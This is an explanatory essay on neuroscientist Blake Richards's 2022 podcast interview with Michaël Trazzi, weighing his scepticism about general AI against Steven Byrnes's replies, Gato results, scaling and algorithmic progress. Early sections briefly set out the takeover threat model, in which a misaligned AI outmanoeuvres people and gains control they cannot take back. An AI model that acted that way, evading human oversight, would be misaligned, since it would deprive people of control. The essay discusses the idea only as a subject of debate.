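# Blake Richards's 2022 interview on The Inside View: his case against existential risk from AI

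## The interview, the guest and the host

In mid-2022 Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher in Montreal, gave a long interview to Michaël Trazzi, host of The Inside View, a podcast about the future of AI. They discussed existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, among other topics. Richards was not very worried. The usual account of how AI could become that dangerous involves a machine that is good at almost everything, including outwitting people, and he did not expect anyone to build one. Trazzi titled the episode "AGI Does Not Exist".

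AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI about as broadly capable as a person, or more so. Part of the dispute is whether "general" means "broad" or "universal". People are general in the broad sense because they can handle a very wide range of problems, but nobody is good at everything. An argument against universal machines may not apply to broad ones.

Developers train an AI system by choosing a loss function, which training pushes down, or a reward function, which training pushes up. The worry about AGI is roughly that a system could get very good at lowering its loss or raising its reward without pursuing what its developers intended. Getting it to pursue what people intend is the problem of alignment. If alignment fails in a system, or a group of systems, that can outmanoeuvre people, the result could be a takeover, in which AI gains control that people cannot take back.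 Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, so AI might go quickly from about as good as people to far beyond them.

This rests on an engineering question about how far scaling leads, where scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. The answer depends a good deal on transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on another. If a bigger language model also gets better at chemistry and negotiating, breadth comes more or less automatically with size. Richards expected the gains to stay fairly close to the training material, in which case developers would have to add other abilities one by one or do without them.

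### AI in mid-2022

The disagreement was reasonable at the time. ChatGPT was still months away. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned only to predict the next piece of a text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after a few examples in the prompt. In April 2022 OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which turned a written description into a picture by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Enthusiasts saw Gato as the beginnings of a general agent, while Richards took its results as evidence for specialisation.

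Richards described the Gato paper as recent, so the interview took place no earlier than May 2022. By mid-September, people were linking to *Response to Blake Richards*, a long reply by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. The episodes before and after it in the podcast's feed covered the same debate. Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, appeared just before Richards in an episode titled "Scale is All You Need". The philosopher Raphaël Millière appeared after Richards and argued against what he called scaling maximalism.

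### A neuroscientist who studies learning

Richards has worked in both neuroscience and AI. According to Mila's *Blake Richards*, he took a first degree in cognitive science and AI at the University of Toronto in 2004 and a doctorate in neuroscience at Oxford in 2010. He was a professor of biology at Toronto, and about to leave for McGill University, when he appeared in CBMM's *A Conversation with Prof. Blake Richards* (2019). When Trazzi interviewed him, he was an assistant professor at McGill, in the Montreal Neurological Institute and the School of Computer Science, and a core faculty member at Mila. He is now an associate professor, is still a member of Mila, and manages research scientists in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team.

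Neuroscientists know Richards for the "deep-learning framework", a 2019 proposal. He led its formulation, according to The Transmitter's article *Blake Richards*. The idea is to describe a brain circuit as an engineer would describe an artificial network, by its wiring, its learning rule and the quantity that learning improves, instead of cataloguing what each neuron responds to.

Much of Richards's work concerns credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions, or which connections in a network, caused a result. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, some of the player's synapses, the connections between neurons, should grow stronger before the next shot and others weaker, but the miss doesn't show which. The problem is harder in a network with layers because, as *Single-phase deep learning in cortico-cortical networks* (Greedy, Pemberton and colleagues, 2022) explains,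 the effect of changing one connection depends on everything downstream of it.

Artificial networks use backpropagation to get around the difficulty. The training software compares the network's output with the right answer and passes the error backwards, layer by layer. To find a unit's error, it adds up the errors of all the units that unit feeds, each weighted by the strength of the connection, and multiplies the sum by how sensitive the unit was to its input at that moment. In symbols, e = r′ · Wᵀe↑, where e↑ stands for the errors in the layer above, Wᵀ for the forward connection strengths read in reverse, and r′ for the sensitivity. Each connection then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end.

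Brains can hardly do this literally. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacles in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*. A backward pathway would need an exact copy of the forward connection strengths, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies strengths from one synapse to another. The error also arrives late, when the neuron may already be processing something else. And a neuron with only one kind of output can't use it to send an error while using it to pass on what it has computed. The older alternative, a chemical signal such as dopamine that reaches many synapses at once, is slow and doesn't single out the synapses responsible for the error.

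In a 2021 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits*, Alexandre Payeur, Jordan Guerguiev, Friedemann Zenke, Richards and Richard Naud proposed a way to open a second channel for the error signal. Their algorithm, burstprop, relies on the shape of the cortex's pyramidal neurons, which receive input from lower areas near the cell body and input from higher areas on the apical dendrite, a long branch extending away from the body. These neurons can fire a single spike or a burst, a rapid volley of spikes. Greedy and colleagues, who built a variant, put spikes less than 16 milliseconds apart into the same burst and count a burst or a lone spike as one "event". Input near the cell body sets how many events the neuron produces, and input to the apical dendrite sets what fraction of them are bursts. One output fibre therefore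 carries both the result of the neuron's computation, in the rate of events, and the error, in the fraction of bursts.

The receiving synapses then have to separate the two signals. In burstprop, the forward connections use synapses that weaken quickly with repeated spikes. These respond to a burst about as they do to a single spike, so they transmit the event rate. The backward connections barely respond to a single spike but respond strongly to several in a row, so in effect they transmit only the bursts.

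Von Hünerbein and colleagues write the learning rule as ΔW ∝ (B − P·S)·E. Here B is the number of bursts, S the number of events, P the share of events that are bursts when there is no error, and E a running average of recent input through the synapse. Suppose a neuron normally turns 20 of every 100 events into bursts. If feedback from above raises that to 30, B − P·S is 10, and recently active synapses grow stronger. If the count drops to 12, they weaken. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity*, a 2022 survey, describes the same rule spike by spike. Every event weakens the synapse a little, and if the event becomes a burst, the synapse then gains more strength than it lost. The rule is designed so that everything in the formula is available at the synapse itself.

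*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), another survey, reports that burstprop has low error rates on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, comparable to those of a form of backpropagation on the same networks. But the versions that simulate individual spikes have solved only small problems, such as the logical function XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). For images, researchers replaced the spikes with averaged rates, which leaves out much of the messiness of a real brain. Burstprop also needs separate phases. In their XOR test, Greedy and colleagues kept each input on for eight seconds and switched off teaching and learning for 7.2 of them so that the network could settle into its normal rate of bursting. When they left the teaching signal on throughout, burstprop lost that baseline and failed to learn, but their variant, which has an extra set of feedback connections to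 cancel the baseline, succeeded. The double use of spikes also doesn't explain how the backward connections come to match the forward ones.

Some biological evidence does support Burstprop. Pyramidal neurons in one deep layer of the cortex burst when input near the cell body coincides with input to the apical dendrite, and recordings from living brains suggest that the share of bursts can follow errors in a detection task. Burstprop is a serious but unproven hypothesis about how the cortex might approximate backpropagation.

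Richards's research programme rests on the assumption that brains and artificial networks may solve the same learning problem by comparable means. This is nearly the opposite of the view that brains have something machines can never have, which a listener might infer from the interview's title alone. He told Trazzi that humans are a "proof of concept" for an intelligence as broad as a human's. Byrnes, who had read many of Richards's papers, assumed they agreed that an AI can do anything a human brain can.

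### Why Trazzi invited a sceptic

An "inside view" is a person's own model of how something works, rather than a guess based on track records or other people's opinions. Trazzi collects such models on his podcast. Many of his guests have worked on AI alignment or governance, and several were much more worried than Richards. Trazzi explained in the notes to a later episode that he sometimes invites people with other views about existential risk so that everyone in AI can talk more and coordinate better. He also made a series of "change my mind" recordings, including one at Mila on the claim that scale is all you need. Richards had by then appeared on a joke chart of opinions about AGI, and when people on Twitter named the edgiest person at Mila, he got more likes than Caballero.

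After the interview, Trazzi published excerpts and his reasons for doing the interview. He did not agree with everything Richards had said, but he wanted people who worry about AI to find out which of their arguments a researcher outside their circle accepts, and which points would change that researcher's mind if settled differently. He advised them to learn a sceptic's position well enough to state its best version, and then to write it up. This was partly a plan for better persuasion. When a reader remarked that the sceptics might be right, Trazzi replied that talking to several of them had already shown him places where the arguments for alignment might be wrong or overconfident.

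Trazzi placed Richards close to Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and who had debated the dangers of AI with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2019. On AGI, Richards said he agreed with LeCun that nobody can build something truly general across all domains. Trazzi also asked his readers to remember that these were intuitions from a podcast. That seems fair, since Richards was thinking aloud in answer to questions, and some of his sentences are looser than he would probably have allowed in print.

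### What they talked about

The conversation ran for more than seventy minutes. According to Trazzi's chapter list, it opened with the joke chart, then covered whether AGI is a coherent concept, whether anyone can build a truly general AI, whether there is some threshold of intelligence that matters, and how to measure intelligence. These topics took up most of the first half hour. Recursive self-improvement took about six minutes. The two then discussed scaling, the "bitter lesson" (Richard Sutton's claim that general methods which exploit more computing power win in the end), and whether general agents need human-like senses. They spent nearly half an hour after that on credit assignment, including burstprop. By Trazzi's account, they mostly discussed the work of Richards's lab in this part, rather than arguing that powerful AI is hard to build. At the end, Trazzi asked what would change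 Richards's mind.

No chapter title mentions alignment, takeover or manipulation. Richards did speak about control and manipulation, but too briefly for his remarks to count as a worked-out theory of AI safety. This report quotes his 2022 remarks from the long excerpts that Trazzi and Byrnes published, not from the complete transcript. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023), he was still sceptical of existential risk, but he relied much more than in 2022 on the idea that intelligence favours cooperation.

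In 2022, Richards broadly held that an AI as general as a person is possible, and perhaps one somewhat more general, but that no single system will do everything people might want. He cited the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning algorithms, in support, but granted that it does not settle the matter for the tasks people care about. He expected separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation, and thought that scale would help to build them, as would careful choice of data and new architectures. He did not expect a runaway process, because an AI that is very good at programming could write a better programmer, but the result would again be good at programming. Nor did he think that such a system would be particularly good at manipulating people or evading their control. He feared human misuse of AI far more than an AI with bad aims of its own, and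 thought that AI would "always reflect our own evils to us". On scaling, he said he would "really buy it" if models grew larger with no change in architecture or in how people feed them data, and nobody could find weird behaviour in them however hard they tried.

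## Can one AI system be good at everything?

Richards based his argument first on a theorem and then on a guess about engineering, and he was open about where the guess began. He told Trazzi that, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning algorithm can beat all the others on every possible task. Each will be good at some tasks and bad at others, or mediocre at all of them. So if AGI means a machine that is good at every possible task, it can't exist.

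He then conceded that this argument was much weaker in practice, because the set of all possible tasks includes many bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. He said there is no mathematical proof that settles whether one system could be good at all the tasks people do want done. His intuition was that a system could be good at "a remarkably wide range of things", but that at some point its designers have to decide which kinds of tasks to favor. Even if that range were as broad as a human being's, or somewhat broader, he didn't expect one system to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit.

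When Trazzi asked why, Richards based his answer on what happens when people train large networks, not on the theorem. He said a large language model transfers impressively to other language tasks and a bit to tasks outside language, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that it transfers to anything you want.

Trazzi's summary, *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, conflated the two. It said Richards believed that a truly general AI would be impossible even if the theorem were restricted to economically valuable tasks. One reader called the argument stupid, saying it would mean humans aren't general either. Another pointed out from the longer transcript that Richards had accepted that AI could be as general as people.

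### What the theorem rules out

Suppose an unknown rule gives each of a finite number of inputs one of m labels, and every possible rule is equally likely. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the label of another. Its guess will be right with probability 1/m, whatever method it uses. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the theorem that assumes all rules are equally likely, and notes that people often use the result to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

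Three inputs, A, B and C, can each be labelled 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. If a learner sees that A and B are both 1, two rules remain, one in which C is 1 and one in which C is 0. A learner that continues the pattern is right under one of them and wrong under the other, and so is a learner that always guesses against the pattern. The same happens for any other pair of labels, so every learner averages 50% on C across the 8 rules.

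Now suppose that only the two constant rules can occur, all 0s or all 1s. The learner that copies the label it has seen is always right, and the contrary learner is always wrong. Both learners work as before, but the world is now regular in a way that happens to suit the first.

Byrnes cut *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022) from his reply to Richards and published it separately. In it, he imagines someone who secretly rolls a die to set the output for each input. Hints about some rolls don't help anyone guess the others. He thinks the theorem has basically nothing to do with AGI, because inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is very unlike guessing die rolls.

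A counting argument makes the difference more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There aren't many short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. An average over all possible rules is therefore an average over almost pure noise, whereas photographs, sentences and protein sequences have structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, that neural networks are biased towards such structure, and that the theorem may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice.

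The expectation that patterns will be simple can still be wrong. Byrnes points out that even Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that favours short programs, does worse than chance forever on some sequences. One can construct such a sequence by always choosing whichever digit the predictor thinks less likely, but nobody needs an AI to predict sequences like these.

So Richards was right that every learner has to make assumptions. But a single assumption, that the data have simple regularities, can hold for proteins, traffic and conversation. The theorem is also about guessing unseen cases, and it doesn't limit how many subjects a trained network can cover.

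In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a fuller case for specialisation than Richards did. They also cite the theorem, then put it "differently": if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. This is a separate argument, about limited energy, and it works only if the tasks share nothing. If learning one task reduces the energy needed to learn the next, the same energy goes much further. How much further depends on the amount of transfer between tasks, which has to be determined by experiment.

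### Gato's transfer results

Richards cited only one experiment, DeepMind's Gato. He said the data showed better transfer "if you train in domain than if you train across all possible tasks".

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes the relevant test. The researchers withheld all data for four tasks and trained versions of the network on different mixtures of the remaining data. One version trained on all of it, one only on data from the same domain as the withheld task, and one only on images and text, with no games or robots. The researchers then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a withheld task, along with a fourth version that learned from the demonstrations alone. To save computing power, they used versions with 364 million parameters, about a third as many as the full Gato.

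| Withheld task | All data against same-domain data | Images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | All data better | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All data slightly better | Worse than no earlier training |
| Gathering apples in a simulated 3D world | No visible difference | Some benefit |
| Boxing on an Atari console | No benefit from either | No benefit |

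This doesn't fit what Richards said, at least on the natural reading. DeepMind did not report that same-domain data beat the full mixture in any of the four tests. A reader of Trazzi's excerpts wrote that training on everything almost always did better than training on the relevant domain alone, but was reluctant to conclude much from one figure. The reader added that Richards would be trivially right if the total number of training episodes were fixed, since relevant data are more useful than irrelevant data. On another reading, Richards was right even without that condition, because same-domain data helped with the pole and the robot arm, while images and text alone had no effect or did harm.

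Another part of the paper would have supported his argument better. The team trained a network of Gato's size and architecture only on Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so at 23. DeepMind's researchers took the gap as a hint that a larger Gato would do better. They had kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delay. The result is good evidence of a trade-off between breadth and performance in a network of 1.2 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether the trade-off persists in much larger ones.

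Gato also transferred well between closely related tasks. Its robot data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones. The researchers then collected 500 demonstrations of blue on green and added some simulated ones. After learning from these, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials, while a network that learned from the blue-on-green data alone succeeded in 0.5%. Richards had said that scaling delivers this sort of transfer to related tasks.

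Other readers at the time were also lukewarm about Gato. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one shared network, but reported DeepMind's hope that scale would change this. Trazzi took the results as evidence against generality being useful. A commenter on his post replied that the results were perhaps weak evidence against "scaling is all you need" and no evidence against AI risk.

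By 2024, an agent of this kind could handle a wide range of tasks while giving up much less performance than Gato had. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a language model, already able to handle images, that its developers trained to manipulate objects, navigate, play video games and operate software. It outperformed some specialist systems and came close to matching others. In one simulated task, picking up objects in places it had never seen, it succeeded 83% of the time and beat a specialist that had learned with access to the simulator's true state.

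### General as broad, general as universal

Byrnes uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in "a general proof", which has to cover every case. He isn't attached to the term AGI, but he wants some term for machines that could occupy the human niche, which now includes living on every continent and walking on the moon.

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had much the same argument in public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. His example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they can't search through enough moves. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it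 is learning, which is close to what Richards said about bets. But Hassabis held that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always limited, so people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true but less damaging than it sounds, because nearly all the other problems are noise of the kind the theorem averages over. Their chess example is better, since playing at a computer's level is a well-defined skill that no human can acquire. However, people have achieved superhuman chess by writing programs that play it.

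They then sort the usual definitions of AGI by how they fail. A machine that matches a well-educated adult wouldn't be general, because adults aren't general either. It isn't feasible to build a machine that achieves goals in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, can't be assessed because the list of tests would keep growing. In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

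This would probably not reassure anyone who worries about AI that can outperform people, because a system that met the definition would be at least as capable as anything Byrnes means by AGI. The paper rejects the term "AGI" and the idea of one uniform network doing everything, but the worry doesn't depend on either.

Richards's objection also doesn't apply to more modest definitions. Togelius (2025), an AI researcher looking for the most defensible form of the concept, suggested a system that can do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that require direct manipulation of the physical world. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and would have to compete with an average professional on quality and cost. Such a system could be very bad at the remaining 10% and still change the world a great deal.

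By late 2023 Richards was objecting to the term AGI for a different reason. On the Super Data Science Podcast he defined intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, a standard of what is desirable. Different norms define different kinds of intelligence, so there is no single quantity that AGI could have more of. The only option is to run a huge collection of tests and see whether a system improves across all of them. He was optimistic that there would be enough data to train systems that are "broadly good at most of the things" by which people measure human intelligence, and he expected larger systems to keep improving across that whole range. This was a considerable change from 2022, when he had predicted separate systems for discovery, robotics and conversation, though he still said he didn't believe in AGI.

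### Byrnes's two pictures of AI

Byrnes suspected that the disagreement came less from words than from the kind of AI each of them pictured. One kind is a fancier GPT or AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins), which does what its training has prepared it to do. The other is more like a very competent person, who can work out how to do a job. If asked to predict a protein's shape, this second AI would download AlphaFold, or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, start reading papers and try to invent it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the line between the two is sharp, but he thought Richards kept saying "as general as a human" while picturing the fancier AlphaFold.

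To show this, he rewrote Richards's list by putting "building a system for" in front of each item, from protein folding, managing traffic and manufacturing materials down to the conversation about the grandmother. Folding a protein and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but building systems for them has quite a lot in common, because in both cases someone has to read up on the subject, work out what kind of system would solve the problem, and get it made.

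Byrnes's example is John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. Byrnes asks whether the young von Neumann could build a state-of-the-art system for folding proteins if he had the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. He also asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard with a robotics lab and money for technicians, or a factory for new materials with money for land and staff. His answer each time is "maybe". He argues that an AI could in principle compute whatever von Neumann's brain does to work all this out. The AI could also copy itself, run perhaps a hundred times faster, and train another AI for anything it was bad at, such as writing advertisements. Byrnes adds that it might also think better than any human, but he treats this as more speculative and doesn't rely on it.

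The example demonstrates little, since it depends on three maybes and 30 years, and it leaves open whether today's training methods lead to such a machine. But Richards can't easily reject it, because he had already granted that an AI as general as a person is possible, and people build systems for unfamiliar jobs. He could still say that nobody will need the artificial von Neumann, because a collection of specialists will do the work better or more cheaply.

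### A society of specialists

Richards partly made this argument himself. He told Trazzi that some people in society specialise in art and others in science, and that society calls on them for different tasks, so as a whole it is good at all of them to some extent. He called this a potential strategy for AI and wondered how far one would call the result an AGI. Byrnes answered that he "absolutely 100%" would call it one.

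Trazzi later made the strongest case he could for specialists. No human alive could build the latest smartphone from scratch, but society can, because specialists teach others what they know before they die. He argued that as AI automates the economy, an AI that specialises in one field will be better in that field than a general one, so we should expect a society of many specialised agents. Goldfeder and colleagues give a technical reason why specialists could do better. When one network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for the same parameters and pull them in different directions, which hurts performance. They expect competition to favour specialists, as it often does among species and firms, and suggest that engineers combine specialists when a job needs several. A small system for a narrow job is also cheaper to run and easier to test.

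But some of the reasons people specialise don't apply to AI. People have brains of a fixed size and short lives. One reader of Trazzi's post remarked that if an AI has to choose between expertise in X and Y, an AI with twice the capacity can have both. Training a second human expert also takes another couple of decades, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it in minutes.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match the specialists if it develops specialised parts internally. Many large networks already do something like this by sending each query through only some of their parameters. Such a network is still one system from the outside, so the choice between one generalist and many specialists depends partly on where we draw the boundary of a system.

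Who assigns the work matters more. If engineers decide in advance which program handles which job, the result is a set of separate tools, and a person has to notice when one is missing and build it. That is roughly the future Richards described. If an AI chooses the tools and builds any that are missing, it is general in Byrnes's sense, however narrow the tools are.

### General models on a specialist's ground

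Protein science is a good test case because it was on Richards's list and because Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their prime example of what specialisation can do. They conclude that nobody should want a single AI for both protein folding and laundry.

Nine months after their paper, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. Design is a different task from predicting how an existing protein folds, but it too had been a task for specialised models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that, for one target, the model first proposed ways two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would support those arrangements.

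In the first round of laboratory tests, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it doesn't suggest that the generalist had overtaken the specialist in the laboratory. In the second round, the task was to rewrite parts of existing antibodies and of nanobodies, their smaller relatives. Of the 182 nanobody designs, 128 bound to the target, and 179 of 272 antibody fragments still bound to it after the changes.

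On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model scored well above it, with 43.7% of designs meeting the criteria against 27.8%. Nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory.

The first round is fair evidence for Richards's view, because the general model needed specialists for two of the steps. It also fits Byrnes's view, since he said to expect a general system that works with specialised tools. But Richards's prediction that scientific discovery and conversation would need separate systems has held up poorly, since GPT-6.2 can both design proteins that bind and talk about your grandmother's visit.

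## Scale, new methods and self-improvement

GPT-6.2's wide range of abilities could have come from size alone or from methods that nobody had in 2022. Richards expected both to matter. He told Trazzi that scale would not be "literally all you need". He said developers had to think carefully about the training data, and he doubted that this would ever change. He also suspected that architecture, the way a network's parts connect and pass information, would matter in the long run, because systems with the right architecture for a type of problem would beat systems without it. His personal bet was on new versions of self-attention "plus other stuff".

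Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. To process a word, the network compares it with the words before it, gives each of them a weight, and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights.

Richards supported his view with an example that was partly wrong. He said that GPT-3 and DALL-E would not exist without diffusion models and transformers, both invented in the previous five years. GPT-3 is a transformer and doesn't use diffusion. The first DALL-E, from January 2021, was also a transformer, and generated images piece by piece, much as GPT-3 generates text. OpenAI switched to diffusion for DALL-E 2. Diffusion models are also slightly older than he said, dating from 2015, though they only began to rival other image generators around 2020. But his main point still holds, because each of these systems needed at least one new method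 as well as scale.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, read Trazzi's excerpts and agreed with almost all of them, but didn't see why they should make anyone less worried about AI. He had a reservation about scale, because he expected that older architectures could have produced something like GPT-3, given many more parameters and much more data and computing power. This would have been so expensive that nobody would have done it by 2022, so he thought Richards was right in practice. They would disagree only if Richards meant that no amount of extra computing power would have been enough. Trazzi thought Richards would accept the claim about cost, but wasn't sure he would accept the stronger one.

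Some evidence supports the stronger claim. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and researchers at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words, when the summary had to cover more text. These networks were small by today's standards, so a vastly larger LSTM might have caught up.

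### The bitter lesson

Trazzi also asked about the "bitter lesson", which Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws from the history of AI. Researchers who want results soon tend to build their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This usually helps for a while, but it takes time away from general methods and tends to complicate the programs in ways that make them worse at using more computing power. As computing gets cheaper, general methods outperform these programs. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where the programs that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

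Richards thought this was half true. He pointed to meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn instead of using a learning method that people designed. On a strong reading of Sutton, such systems should perform better. Richards said that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they had not yet outperformed systems trained with "model-free" components, which learn what leads to reward without building a model of the world.

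His other examples, transformers and diffusion, are consistent with Sutton's view, since he recommends general methods that improve with more computing power. They do count against the slogan "scale is all you need", but that is a different claim. Richards disagrees with Sutton when he predicts that architectures fitted to particular problems will win, and the record on that prediction since 2022 is mixed.

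Sutton himself doesn't think that scaling today's models is enough. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called large language models a dead end. As Patel understands the argument, these models can't learn on the job, so however large they get, they will need a new architecture that can. Language models have improved a lot since that interview, so "dead end" looks premature, but it is still odd to cite Sutton for the view that architecture no longer matters.

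### What drove the progress

Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer and has data that nobody outside the AI companies had in 2022. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computing power, has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are consistent, since researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which new methods work.

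Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists some of Kaplan's examples, which compare pretraining loss with an index of overall capability.

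| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made largely by scaling up pretraining, predicts text better than either but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet predict text nearly equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.

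This is good evidence for Richards, although part of the gain came from scaling. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, and o3 uses more when it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. But developers needed a new method before they could scale in that way.

Other estimates also suggest that the second stage matters a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and whose base models predict text equally well. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning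 took off. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attribute to reasoning models.

Measuring algorithmic progress over several years requires comparing models that never took the same tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. Roughly, a model's expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where C is its capability, D is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of one half. With all the models on one scale, researchers can compare the computing power needed to reach a given capability in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved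 about sixfold a year.

If that rate held for four years, the total gain would be 6⁴, or about 1,300-fold. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then have needed about 10²⁹ with the methods of four years ago, far more than any developer has used. Shah may be right that older methods could have produced the same capabilities in principle, but the computing power required would have been wildly impractical. The sixfold figure includes anything that improves performance for a given amount of computing power, so it covers both better data and better architectures, which Richards had named.

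### Learning from results that arrive late

Richards also thought that scale might not solve the problem of credit assignment over time, such as connecting an action to an outcome felt a month later. He said that AI systems in 2022 couldn't do this. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why it is hard.

An agent usually values an action by adding up the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ, the discount, is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004%. If the agent acts once a minute, a reward 30 days away is 43,200 steps away and counts for almost nothing.

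Setting γ to 0.9999 raises the weight at 1,000 steps to about 0.90. But the agent then credits thousands of actions for one result, and most of them had nothing to do with it. It needs many attempts to average out the noise, and a month-long project takes too long to repeat that often.

Richards's example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player scores no points until picking up a key in the first room, which requires climbing down ladders, swinging from a rope and jumping over a rolling skull. A DeepMind system that mastered many other Atari games scored zero. Richards said random exploration is "garbage" here because "you die constantly".

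Researchers at Uber got around this in 2018 with a method called Go-Explore. It records the places it has reached and how it got there, picks a promising one, returns to it, and explores at random from there. Suppose there are 20 traps in a row and a random player survives each with probability one half. If it starts over after each death, it gets through about once in a million attempts. If it can restart from the last trap it passed, it needs about 40 attempts in all. Once Go-Explore has found successful routes, it trains a network on them so that the network can cope with small disturbances.

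One reader of Trazzi's post took this to mean that long-term credit assignment was solved, which seems premature. Montezuma's Revenge is mainly a problem of exploration, because an agent can't learn which actions led to a reward it has never received. The early version of Go-Explore also relied on reloading saved game states, which an agent running a business or a laboratory can't do.

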